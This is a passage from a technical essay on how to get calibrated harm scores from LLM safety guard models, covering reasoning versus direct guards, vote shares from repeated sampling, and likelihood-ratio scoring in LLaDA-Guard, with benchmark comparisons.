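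*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Na trained the same Llama-3.2-1B model twice on the GuardReasoner data, once to write the trace and the verdict and once to write only the verdict. Over three runs each, the average F1 was 81.35% with the trace and 81.42% without it. The paper also introduces LeanGuard, a smaller, 395-million-parameter guard that classifies in a single pass. It reached an F1 of 82.9% with about a hundredth of the inference compute of a reasoning guard.

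LeanGuard also has much higher recall at 1% false positives, 44.8% against 10.1% for the reasoning guard. This agrees with the results of Chegini and colleagues but adds only limited support, because the two guards have different architectures and the paper doesn't report strict-threshold recall for the Llama model trained without traces.

Na also argues that the trace justifies a verdict the guard has already reached, and that reasoning overturns only about 5% of first verdicts. But the 5.08% comes from sampling new traces and taking a majority vote, so it measures how often the verdict changes from one set of traces to another. A guard whose reasoning reversed its initial verdict in the same way on every run would score zero. To measure how often reasoning overturns a verdict, the label has to be read both before and after the trace. Chegini and colleagues did this and found that reasoning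 reversed 64% of Llama-3 8B's initial false positives.

A second test avoids this problem. Na fitted a linear classifier to the guard's internal state at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the trace. The confidence in harm was about 0.67 near the beginning and 0.67 at the end. If those figures are averages over many inputs, confidence could still have risen for some inputs and fallen for others. A guard trained on traces that support the correct label could plausibly keep its first verdict throughout its reasoning, but neither test establishes that it does.

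Both papers have the same sole author and propose guards that don't reason. Their shared accuracy result is credible because the Llama comparison changes only the trace. The calibration result is weaker evidence about generative guards, because ResponseGuard is a classifier with its own output layer. Removing the trace also isn't enough to calibrate a generative guard, since Qwen3Guard and WildGuard answer directly and *Safety Reconstructed* still finds their confidence unreliable.

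### Getting a number from gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is probably the clearest practical case, because reasoning is central to its design. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights, 20b and 120b, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. The operator supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about how it applies to the content before labelling it. The operator can set the length of the reasoning to low, medium or high.

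Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, a library that gives different guards a common interface, leaves the score field empty for gpt-oss-safeguard because, according to the library's page on the model, it produces a discrete verdict and not a calibrated probability. The library returns the verdict and the full generated text, including the reasoning. If it can't find a verdict, it returns a flag and treats the content as a violation.

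Leaving the score field empty is better than reporting a 0.9999 that looks like a probability of harm, but it gives the operator only one operating point. The same page lists the model as flagging 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 43.9% of those in OR-Bench. An operator who finds those rates too high has no threshold to raise and can only change the policy, the reasoning setting or the model.

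The stated reason for the empty field also applies to guard models that don't reason. Llama Guard writes a discrete verdict too, and its label-token probability isn't calibrated either. Anyone can run gpt-oss-safeguard locally, so the software can get several numbers from it.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model outputs its reasoning and its answer in separate channels. If the policy asks for a single character, 0 or 1, the software should read the probabilities of those digits at the first position of the answer channel, because the first generated token belongs to the reasoning. Scores will probably be close to 0 or 1, especially since gpt-oss was one of the model families that reproduced this polarization on scientific questions.

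*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) stores the difference between the two log-probabilities for judgements about AI agents' memory, which separates scores that would otherwise round to 1. After a trace, however, those differences may reflect only how the trace is worded. The score is more reliable for finding exceptions. If the label has a probability of only 0.6, the trace may have ended without a conclusion or hit the length limit, and a person should look at the case.

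The software can leave the reasoning channel empty and read the same two digits. This gives the direct score from the experiments above, which should spread out more than a score read after reasoning. An operator would have to test it on labelled data before using it, because OpenAI trained the model to reason from the policy, and a low reasoning setting is not the same as no reasoning.

**A stated confidence.** One sample output in OpenAI's guide includes the field "confidence": "high". A scale of a few words produces even more ties than a number does, and such a field may also be a poor measure of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in an answer and later to decide whether to give that answer to a user. The rating predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer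 was right. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, including gpt-oss-120b.

**A level defined by the policy.** The guide's example policy on spam has four levels, and the model returns one of them instead of a yes or no. An operator could block content at the third level or above and review content at the second. But the levels mix confidence with severity, which are better kept apart. The middle levels include the words "medium confidence" and "strong confidence", while the top one is "maximum severity". Under the policy, the model should also lower the severity by one level if a case is unclear. A doubtful phishing message and a clear case of repetitive advertising can therefore get the same level.

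### Whether accuracy and reasons matter more than a smooth score

A defender of reasoning guards can reply that many operators never adjust a threshold and want correct decisions with an explanation that a reviewer or an affected user can read. OpenAI makes this argument for gpt-oss-safeguard, saying that most classifiers return a confidence score and need retraining when the policy changes, while this model applies a new policy immediately and cites the rule that the content breaks.

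The case for reasoning is strong when an operator has a new policy and no labelled data. In OpenAI's internal test, models had to apply several policies to the same text and were counted as correct only if they got all of them right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3%, against 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was trained from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. All of these models reason, so the test is better evidence for the extra training on policies than for reasoning. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

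Accuracy is a weaker argument for a filter that must run on all traffic. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and the fine-tuned Llama's average rates on the benchmarks applied to them.

| How the guard is used | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 769 | 15,147 |
| Reasoning, 1% limit | 138 | 990 |
| No reasoning, 1% limit | 400 | 990 |

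The first row has the higher accuracy on the benchmarks, but few services could block 15,000 harmless messages to stop 769 harmful ones. If the false-positive rate of the verdicts after reasoning were already below the operator's limit, as it nearly is for QwQ-32B on CovidQA, the operator would have little need for a finer score.

Na argues that readable reasons don't affect the verdict but concedes that they are useful in themselves. A reviewer can check a cited rule against the text whether or not the rule caused the decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model was given, so the reasons need that check.

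Operators can use different kinds of guard for different messages. OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses its internal reasoning model only on the content they select. *SafeLens* (2026), a guard for video, similarly uses a fast first stage to decide the clear cases and sends anything below a confidence threshold to a slower stage that reasons. Its first stage has a calibration error of 0.054, or 0.031 for cases with a confidence above 0.9, so the threshold has a fairly reliable meaning. In such a system, the fast guard provides the adjustable score, and the reasoning guard has to provide only a verdict and its reasons.

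## Measuring agreement across repeated samples

When a guard reasons before its verdict, a single run gives a score for a single trace. An operator can cover more traces by running the guard several times on the same content with random sampling switched on. Sampling agreement is the share of n runs that return "unsafe":

score = (runs that return "unsafe") / n

Seven "unsafe" verdicts in ten runs give 0.7, which is not necessarily a calibrated probability of harm.

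Some runs may hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. If six runs return "unsafe", two return "safe" and two return no verdict, the score is 0.60 over all ten runs and 0.75 over the eight with a verdict. Excluding the failed runs is analogous to renormalizing label-token probabilities. As with those probabilities, it is sensible to log the number of failures separately.

### Sampling a guard that writes only a label

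For a guard that doesn't reason, sampling adds noise to a number the software could have read directly. At temperature 1, each run returns "unsafe" with a probability equal to the label-token probability p. The vote share is therefore an estimate of p, with a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If p is 0.88, as in the first worked example, ten runs will return at least eight "unsafe" verdicts about 89% of the time. A single call that reads the logits gives 0.88 exactly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends next-token probabilities for benchmarks without reasoning because they eliminate this sampling noise.

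Sampling is still useful if the interface doesn't return token probabilities, but the temperature should be 1. At a temperature of 0.7, a logit difference of 2 becomes 2.86, and the vote share approaches 0.95 instead of 0.88 as the number of runs grows. Top-p sampling, which cuts off the least probable tokens, can distort the score more. If "safe" has a probability of 0.96 and the cumulative limit is 0.95, the software never draws "unsafe", so the score is zero regardless of the number of runs.

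If a guard outputs only a label, the operator can correct for a known sampling temperature T by multiplying the log-odds of the vote share by T. This doesn't work for a guard that reasons before it answers, because the temperature also changes which reasoning traces it generates.

Lowering the temperature to zero makes runs agree more, but it discards the differences that the vote share is meant to measure. It also doesn't make hosted models fully repeatable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often general-purpose language models changed their verdicts when they judged the same text again. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes probably come from rounding and how the server batches requests.

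### Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

When a guard model reasons before giving its verdict, repeated runs estimate the average of p(unsafe | content, trace) over its possible reasoning traces. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes the same average for question answering, with each possible rationale weighted by its probability.

Let q₁ to q_n be the probabilities of "unsafe" after n sampled traces, and let v_i be 1 if run i writes "unsafe" and 0 if it writes "safe". There are two ways to estimate the average, which is written m below:

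vote share = (v₁ + … + v_n) / n

mean probability = (q₁ + … + q_n) / n

Both equal m on average if the guard samples its final label at temperature 1. If it always writes the more probable label, a trace with q = 0.6 counts as a full vote, and the vote share instead estimates how often q exceeds 0.5.

The two estimates differ in their variance. Each v is 0 or 1, so its variance is m(1 − m). The law of total variance splits this into a part that comes from differences between traces and a part that comes from drawing a label at random after each trace. With E for an average over traces,

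m(1 − m) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Averaging the probabilities skips the random draw of the label, which removes the second part:

variance of the vote share = m(1 − m) / n

variance of the mean probability = (m(1 − m) − E[q(1 − q)]) / n

Since q(1 − q) is never negative, the mean probability never has the larger variance. Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellization, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses it to measure how far apart two language models are.

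The size of the gain depends on how close the traces' probabilities are to 0 or 1. The first row below is the earlier sealed-barrel example, and the second has the same split between traces but less extreme probabilities.

| Probability of "unsafe" after each kind of trace | m | Standard error of vote share, n = 10 | Standard error of mean probability, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (60% of traces) or 0.01 (40%) | 0.598 | 0.155 | 0.152 |
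| 0.80 (60% of traces) or 0.30 (40%) | 0.600 | 0.155 | 0.077 |

In the second row, averaging ten probabilities is as precise as counting forty votes. In the first, averaging is barely more precise than voting, because q(1 − q) is close to zero when each trace puts the probability near 0 or 1. Averaging and voting would therefore give nearly the same estimate for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, whose label scores were almost all at those extremes in Na's test.

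Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a milder version of this effect in models that rate responses from 1 to 9. With the scale converted to 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating probabilities was 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first and 0.103 when it didn't. For Llama-3.1-8B, using the mean rating instead of the most probable one raised accuracy by 7.1 points without an explanation and by 3.1 points with one. Each response had only one explanation, so these figures don't include the variation between explanations that repeated sampling would capture.

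If the label probabilities are available, averaging them is still a better default than counting votes. It requires no extra samples and breaks some ties between cases with the same number of votes, though the resulting order of those cases may depend on little more than how the traces are worded.

The evidence for weighting each vote by the model's confidence is poor. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven weighting methods with eight models on five sets of mathematics and exam questions. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons.

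### Resolution and cost

When the true vote share is 0.9, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.095 with ten runs and 0.03 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

Ten runs can produce only 11 different scores, from 0/10 to 10/10. A case with a true share of 0.9 has a 35% chance of getting all ten votes (0.9¹⁰), which would tie it with the most blatant violations. The true share is still uncertain after a score of 10/10, even though the standard error formula gives zero. A true share of 0.74 would produce ten votes out of ten about 5% of the time. With 100 runs, a true share of 0.97 would produce a unanimous vote about as often.

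As with stated ratings, ties at the top of the scale can make a strict threshold impossible. If the guard calls 2% of harmless cases unsafe in all ten runs, recall at 1% false positives is zero, even if it also calls every harmful case unsafe in all ten. A hundred runs would solve the problem if the guard's true rate of calling these harmless cases unsafe were about 0.9, since almost none of them would get a hundred unsafe votes. If the guard calls them unsafe in every run, more sampling won't help.

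Ties may be very common. Na resampled the reasoning of GuardReasoner-VL-3B five times for each input, at a moderate temperature, and compared the verdicts in pairs. Two runs disagreed on 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of images. At that rate, ten runs would all agree on at least 100% − 9 × 2.5% = 77.5% of text inputs, which would therefore score exactly 0 or 1. A higher temperature might spread the votes more.

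Computation increases in proportion to the number of runs. GuardReasoner-VL-3B generates about 238 tokens per verdict, so ten runs generate about 2,400 tokens and take more than a minute and a half if done one after another. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) requests eight completions in one API call and averages their scores. With a single call, the server can usually process the prompt once, but it still has to generate eight outputs.

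*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports the cost of a guard that checks blockchain-based organizations for malicious proposals, whose code doesn't match their description. One pass costs $0.016 at GPT-4o rates, so ten would cost $0.16, or $160,000 for a million proposals. Chat messages are probably cheaper to judge, but sampling every message repeatedly would still be hard to justify. A more sensible approach is to use a direct score first and sample only the cases near the threshold.

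Estimating a guard's average result on a benchmark takes far fewer runs per question than a decision about one message does, because sampling errors on different questions largely cancel in the average. In Miller's example, where the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs per question halve the variance of the benchmark average compared with one run, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

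### Errors that repeat in every run

A vote share measures how stable a verdict is, so it can't reveal a mistake that the guard makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. A guard that always classifies a harmless slang term as a threat would make such an error, and its vote share would stay at 1.0 however many samples were drawn.

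Na's disagreement rate allows a rough estimate of how often a guard repeats its errors. Two runs disagree on an average of 2.5% of text cases. Either run is equally likely to be the wrong one, so the first is wrong and the second right on about 1.25% of cases. Suppose the guard gets 15% of its verdicts wrong. Then both runs are wrong on 13.75% of cases, and the second run repeats about 92% of the first run's errors. The 15% is a guess, since Na doesn't give the guard's error rate, but it is plausible for a guard with an F1 of about 79% on both text prompts and text responses. At an error rate of 10%, the second run would still repeat 87.5% of the errors.

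Outside moderation, Althoubi tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights and eight runs per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, the probability of a match rose from 0.65 to 0.77. This measure doesn't transfer directly to a guard with two labels, because two wrong verdicts always match. But the result shows that independently sampled traces can lead to the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

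Althoubi also summarizes a result in which a detector that looks for differences in meaning between samples had an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, which is worse than guessing.

### Repeated runs, reworded prompts and different models

An operator could also get ten votes from ten versions of the prompt or ten different models, but the resulting vote shares would measure different things. Repeated runs with the same model and prompt show how much the verdict depends on random sampling. Varying the prompt shows how much it depends on the way the task is presented, and varying the model also reflects differences in training.

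In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) separated these sources by having seven general-purpose models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They used 12 task designs, which varied whether the model got the two questions together, whether it got tweets one or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each combination three times at temperature 1.

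Median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 between runs of the same model and design. It was 0.76 between designs, even though Reiter and colleagues first took the most common label from each set of three runs, which should have removed much of the random variation. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B was not stable even across identical runs, with agreement ranging from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the design.

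In the same experiment, repeated runs captured little of the uncertainty. For the estimated share of offensive tweets, the margin of error from the choice of tweets alone was 1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs raised it to 1.6, adding task design raised it to 11.1, and adding the choice of model raised it to 12.8. An operator who ran one model many times with one prompt would therefore have seen very stable results despite the large overall margin of error.

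Safety judges can be unstable in the same way. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an AI agent correctly refuses an illegal request, but a judge wrongly labels the agent unsafe in the original run and all three reruns. The verdict changes to safe when an irrelevant exception is moved to the front of the policy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six models on about 350 safety prompts in six languages and found that the judges often disagreed on the same input.

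Votes from several models can reveal an error that one model repeats, if the others don't make it too. But the vote share then depends on which models are used. Three "unsafe" votes from five models don't mean that any one of them would flag the content in 60% of its runs. It is better to log the vote share for each model and prompt before combining them.

### Tests of voting in moderation

There is little direct evidence on how well vote shares work as harm scores. Na counts the verdicts that changed but doesn't use the votes to rank content. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran moderation systems five times and found a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 0.0074 across 45 configurations. But most of those runs used temperature 0, and accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

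In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) ran the closest test of a vote share as a score. They used GPT-5.4-Nano on 1,000 items from a hate-speech dataset that includes every annotator's rating. The task was to find the quarter of items on which the annotators disagreed most, so the results are about which cases to send for review, not which to block.

Wawer and Chudziak ran the same prompt ten times at temperature 0.7 and measured how many runs agreed with the most common answer. This measure's area under the ROC curve was 0.64, slightly above the 0.61 for a stated confidence. They also tried five prompts, each with a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and measured how evenly the votes were split. This reached 0.66 with half as many calls. The difference between 0.64 and 0.66 is too small to be conclusive on 1,000 items, and they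 didn't measure how much the results vary between repeats of the experiment.

Comparing the written justifications as well as the votes helped more. Wawer and Chudziak measured how similar the five justifications were and sorted the items by whether the reasoning and the verdicts agreed. This raised the area to 0.72, close to the 0.73 of a classifier trained on 200 items with known human disagreement. Similar reasoning with different verdicts was a particularly useful sign that people might also disagree. A vote share discards this information, even though sampling a reasoning guard already produces the text.

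A few runs may be enough for the final verdict. *Mind the Gap* tested majority votes over one, three, five and seven runs on 144 labelled proposals. Recall rose from 93.2% with one run to 97.7% with three and then stayed the same, while F1 rose from 0.812 to 0.843 and then fell slightly. The recall figures imply that 44 proposals were malicious, and that a single run missed three of them and each larger vote missed one. The gain in recall therefore comes from two borderline proposals.

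## Scoring the text under each label

All the scores so far estimate how probable a label is, given the text. A language model can also estimate how probable the text is, given each label (safe or unsafe). The harm score comes from comparing these two probabilities.

### The likelihood ratio

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the input starts with a label, these become probabilities under that label. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

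s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

which is a sum with one term per token. A positive score favours "unsafe". Suppose a user asks "How do I kill a Python process?" and only three words have different probabilities under the two labels.

| Word | Probability if unsafe | Probability if safe | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 0.010 | 0.002 | 5 | 1.61 |
| Python | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.125 | −2.08 |
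| process | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The ratios multiply to 0.5, so s = −0.69. "Kill" counts towards harm, but "Python" more than cancels it.

Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, call a model that scores the text under each label a channel model, and note that it has to predict every word of the input. With few or no changes to the language model's parameters, their channel models did better than models that predicted the label, mainly because their results varied less and their worst results were better. The paper recommends channel models when labelled examples are few or unbalanced.

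A sum over tokens grows with the length of the text. If each token favours "unsafe" by 0.05, a 100-token message scores 5 and a 400-token message scores 20, which implies near-certainty even though each token is very weak evidence. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used the ratio in *GeDi* to steer a larger model away from toxic text. They divided each log-likelihood by the number of tokens and multiplied it by a learned scale. This reduces the effect of length, but the result is no longer the probability given by Bayes' rule.

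### From a ratio to a probability of harm

Bayes' rule combines the ratio with the base rate π, the share of all messages that are harmful:

p(unsafe | text) = sigmoid(s + log(π / (1 − π)))

With equal priors (π = 0.5), the added term is zero and the probability is sigmoid(s), which is 0.33 for the Python question. At a base rate of 1%, the added term is log(1/99) = −4.6, and the probability falls to 0.005.

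| Score s | Equal priors | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A message that scores 0.99 under equal priors is therefore as likely to be harmless as harmful when only 1% of traffic is harmful.

The same correction applies to a label-token probability, but that probability already reflects the base rate in the guard's training data, so the software has to remove that rate before applying the new one. If 70% of the training examples were unsafe, a calibrated score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by 3/7 removes the old rate, and multiplying by 1/99 applies the new rate of 1%. This leaves odds of 3 to 7, or a probability of 0.30.

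The correction assumes that the harmless messages in real traffic resemble those in the training data. Safety datasets contain many harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify. The base rate is also hard to measure. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 500 would contain about five of them, and the estimated rate could easily be off by half. An operator who only needs a threshold can skip the correction, because it doesn't change how messages are ranked.

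### How LLaDA-Guard estimates the two likelihoods

*Safety Reconstructed* applies likelihood-ratio scoring to moderation in a guard called LLaDA-Guard. Its base model is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion language model. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the model predict all of them at once from the visible ones, on both sides. Such a model doesn't give the exact probability of a text, so LLaDA-Guard estimates it as follows:

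1. Put the label "unsafe" in the input and hide a random subset of the tokens in the text to be judged.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the true tokens at the hidden positions.
3. Multiply by the length of the text divided by the number of hidden tokens, to scale the sum up to the whole text.
4. Repeat with other random subsets and take the average.
5. Do the same with the label "safe", and subtract.

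With M for the judged text, S₁ to S_K for the hidden subsets and y for the label, the estimate for one label is

ℓ(y) = (1/K) × sum over k of (|M| / |S_k|) × (sum over hidden tokens i of log p(x_i | visible tokens, y))

and the score is ŝ = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe). For a prompt, the model sees only the label and the unhidden part of the prompt. For a response, it also sees the whole prompt.

The default setting hides 15% of the tokens and uses three subsets per label. If a prompt has 20 tokens, each subset has three tokens and the scaling factor is 20/3.

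| Subset | Sum if unsafe | Sum if safe | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.5 | −4.7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | −4.0 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 |

The average is 2.2, which gives a harm score of 0.90 under equal priors. Used alone, the subsets would have given scores of 0.9997, 0.12 and 0.66.

### How good the estimate is

Nie and colleagues needed 128 random subsets for stable likelihoods, and over 1,000 when they hid each token independently. The three that LLaDA-Guard uses may still be enough, because the guard needs only the difference between two likelihoods. If both labels use the same subsets, as the description of LLaDA-Guard suggests, much of the noise cancels. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *LLaDA 1.5* for a related case, in which two models score the same text. For example, if each estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the difference has a standard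 deviation of 14.1 if the estimates are independent, but only 1.4 if their correlation is 0.99.

Zhu and colleagues also show that noise in a score biases any curved function of it, such as the probability, even if the score is right on average. If the true score is 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be 5 or −1, the probability averages 0.63 instead of 0.88. This is consistent with a result on LLaDA-Guard's validation data, where using several subsets instead of one mainly improved calibration.

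The fixed 15% rate causes a second error, which more subsets wouldn't remove. The lower bound on the log-likelihood that Nie and colleagues use averages over all rates, from a single hidden token to the entire text. At a low rate, the model can predict most of the hidden words from the visible ones. Suppose "credit card" is ten times as probable in an unsafe prompt as in a safe one. If the model can see "card", it will predict "credit" under either label, and the difference almost vanishes. The tenfold difference appears only when both words are hidden, which happens in about 2% of subsets. LLaDA-Guard's ŝ is therefore better described as a learned score than as a measured likelihood ratio.

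The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Safety Reconstructed* cites in support of scoring the text under each label, doesn't favour that method over predicting the label from the text. According to the lemma, no test catches more harmful texts at the same false-positive rate than a threshold on the true likelihood ratio. But by Bayes' rule, the true p(unsafe | text) ranks texts in the same order, so a threshold on it works equally well. Any advantage of either method has to come from what a model learns in training.

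### The two parts of the training loss

The training loss is

L = L_mod + λ × L_gen

L_mod is the cross-entropy between sigmoid(ŝ) and the correct label. For the 20-token prompt above, it is −log 0.90 = 0.10 if the prompt is unsafe and −log 0.10 = 2.3 if it is safe. L_mod depends only on the difference between the two likelihoods, so it can be low even if the model predicts the text badly under both labels. L_gen is −ℓ(correct label), which rewards the model for predicting the hidden tokens well. *Safety Reconstructed* doesn't give λ, the weight on L_gen.

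The training data consisted of 40,000 examples from WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, half safe and half unsafe, so equal priors match the training mix but not ordinary traffic.

### Results on seven benchmarks

*Safety Reconstructed* compares LLaDA-Guard with twelve other guards on benchmarks not used for training. F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve are averages over six sets, in percent. The calibration error (ECE) also includes PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The last column gives the percentage of PHTest prompts that each guard allowed.

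| Guard | F1 | Precision-recall area | ECE | PHTest passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.91 | 92.66 | 0.0875 | 87.9 |
| WildGuard | 84.83 | 92.73 | 0.1091 | 77.0 |
| NemoGuard | 83.23 | 90.58 | 0.1263 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.75 | 94.06 | 0.1384 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.05 | 87.34 | 0.0951 | 94.8 |

LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1, but it leads WildGuard by less than a tenth of a point, and Qwen3Guard ranks texts better. LLaDA-Guard has a lower calibration error than Qwen3Guard on six of the seven datasets, but the lowest of all thirteen guards on only one. Its average calibration error is slightly lower than Llama Guard 3's, but without BeaverTails, Llama Guard 3 would have the lower average (0.067 against 0.079).

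Qwen3Guard's figures also depend on how its third label, "Controversial", is counted. The comparison uses strict mode, which counts it as unsafe. On ToxicChat, LLaDA-Guard's F1 of 77.6% is higher than Qwen3Guard's in strict mode but lower than the 82.8% that Zhao and colleagues reported for Qwen3Guard in loose mode. Some of Qwen3Guard's calibration error may therefore come from a policy that is stricter than the benchmarks' labels.

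Another test paired each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses flagged as unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The rise was less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and responses. A guard can evidently avoid this fault without likelihood-ratio scoring.

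Ignoring the prompt completely wouldn't give the right probability either, because Bayes' rule requires the base rate of unsafe responses to that prompt. If 1% of responses to harmless prompts and 40% of responses to harmful prompts are unsafe, a response with s = 1 has a 0.03 probability of being unsafe when the prompt is harmless and 0.64 when it is harmful. Equal priors for safe and unsafe would give 0.73 in both cases.

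### Revealing a prompt from left to right

*Safety Reconstructed* tests how guards react to individual phrases by revealing each XSTest prompt from left to right, 10% at a time, and computing the harm score at each step. Guards that predict a verdict often jump from a low score to near-certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appears, while LLaDA-Guard's score changes more gradually. In variants of one prompt, moving that phrase could reverse the other guards' decisions.

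A jump can be correct, though the paper interprets the jumps as a sign of shortcuts. If a phrase is 100 times as common in unsafe prompts as in safe ones, then by Bayes' rule that phrase alone raises the probability that a prompt is unsafe from 0.10 to 0.92. The unfinished prompts are also unlike the complete ones that guards normally judge. On the complete versions of the XSTest prompts used in the test, LLaDA-Guard, which has the smoother score, is less accurate than WildGuard (an F1 of 88.8% against 94.6%) and less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.053 against 0.033).

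The reversal after moving a phrase is better evidence of a fault. A separate test moved the harmful phrase to different positions within harmless filler. LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed near its peak, while several other guards' F1 fell. However, LLaDA reads text in both directions, so LLaDA-Guard's stable F1 may come from the base model rather than the scoring method.

### Whether scoring the text discourages shortcuts

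*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that a classifier trained to predict labels can get most examples right from one shortcut feature, such as a word common in toxic comments. Its loss on those examples then approaches zero, so it learns little else from them. A model trained to predict the text given its label can always improve its prediction of some token, so it keeps learning from all the examples.

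Li and colleagues tested this on CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, using the same architecture and number of parameters for each training method. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group of comments where the classifier does worst.

| What the model learns to predict | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
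| The text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The text, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The model in the second row also learned from every token, yet it did no better on the worst group. This suggests that the benefit comes from predicting tokens under a label, and that training on more tokens isn't enough. Predicting them under a label also lowers overall accuracy by almost 12 points, which few operators would accept unless they expected traffic very different from their training data.

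The benefit also depends on the data. In simulations with a simpler generative classifier, Li and colleagues found that it ignored a misleading feature when the real feature was reliable. When they made the real feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than a conventional classifier on both familiar and shifted data. Harmfulness may well be a noisy feature, since annotators often disagree about it.

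LLaDA-Guard is only partly an example of this method. Its L_mod term is an ordinary classification loss, and the model could reduce it by making a single word much more likely under "unsafe" and ignoring the label everywhere else. Only L_gen counteracts this. Krause and colleagues combined the same two kinds of loss and found that the classification term made their model a better classifier but a worse predictor of text. LLaDA-Guard also scores only some of the tokens when it judges a text. Its three random subsets of 15% cover about 39% of them, and the rest serve only as context.

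Evidence that scoring the text improves calibration is mixed. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets. With little training data, 12-layer models that scored the text under each label were better calibrated on seven of the nine than similar models that predicted the label after the text. But on film reviews with five sentiment levels, a conventional classifier with its own output layer was well calibrated at every amount of training data.

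### What the LLaDA-Guard experiments separate

LLaDA-Guard differs from Qwen3Guard in base model, training data, loss and label set as well as scoring direction, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences lowered the calibration error.

One experiment in *Safety Reconstructed* does isolate the effect of scoring direction. It uses the trained LLaDA-Guard but reads the probability of a label token placed after the text. Average F1 on five benchmarks is 79.2% with this method and 83.3% with likelihood-ratio scoring (the paper's table prints 86.0%, which doesn't match the differences it lists). The area under the precision-recall curve is 88.9% and 91.6%, respectively. But LLaDA-Guard was trained for likelihood-ratio scoring, which put the label-token method at a disadvantage. The comparison also omits calibration error, the measure on which LLaDA-Guard's advantage is largest.

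A fair test would fine-tune LLaDA on the same 40,000 examples to predict the label, then compare its calibration with LLaDA-Guard's. A second test would fine-tune an ordinary left-to-right model to score the text under each label, which would separate the effect of the scoring direction from that of masked diffusion. Until someone runs these tests, it remains unclear whether likelihood-ratio scoring accounts for LLaDA-Guard's low calibration error.

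### Cost and a use for the token scores

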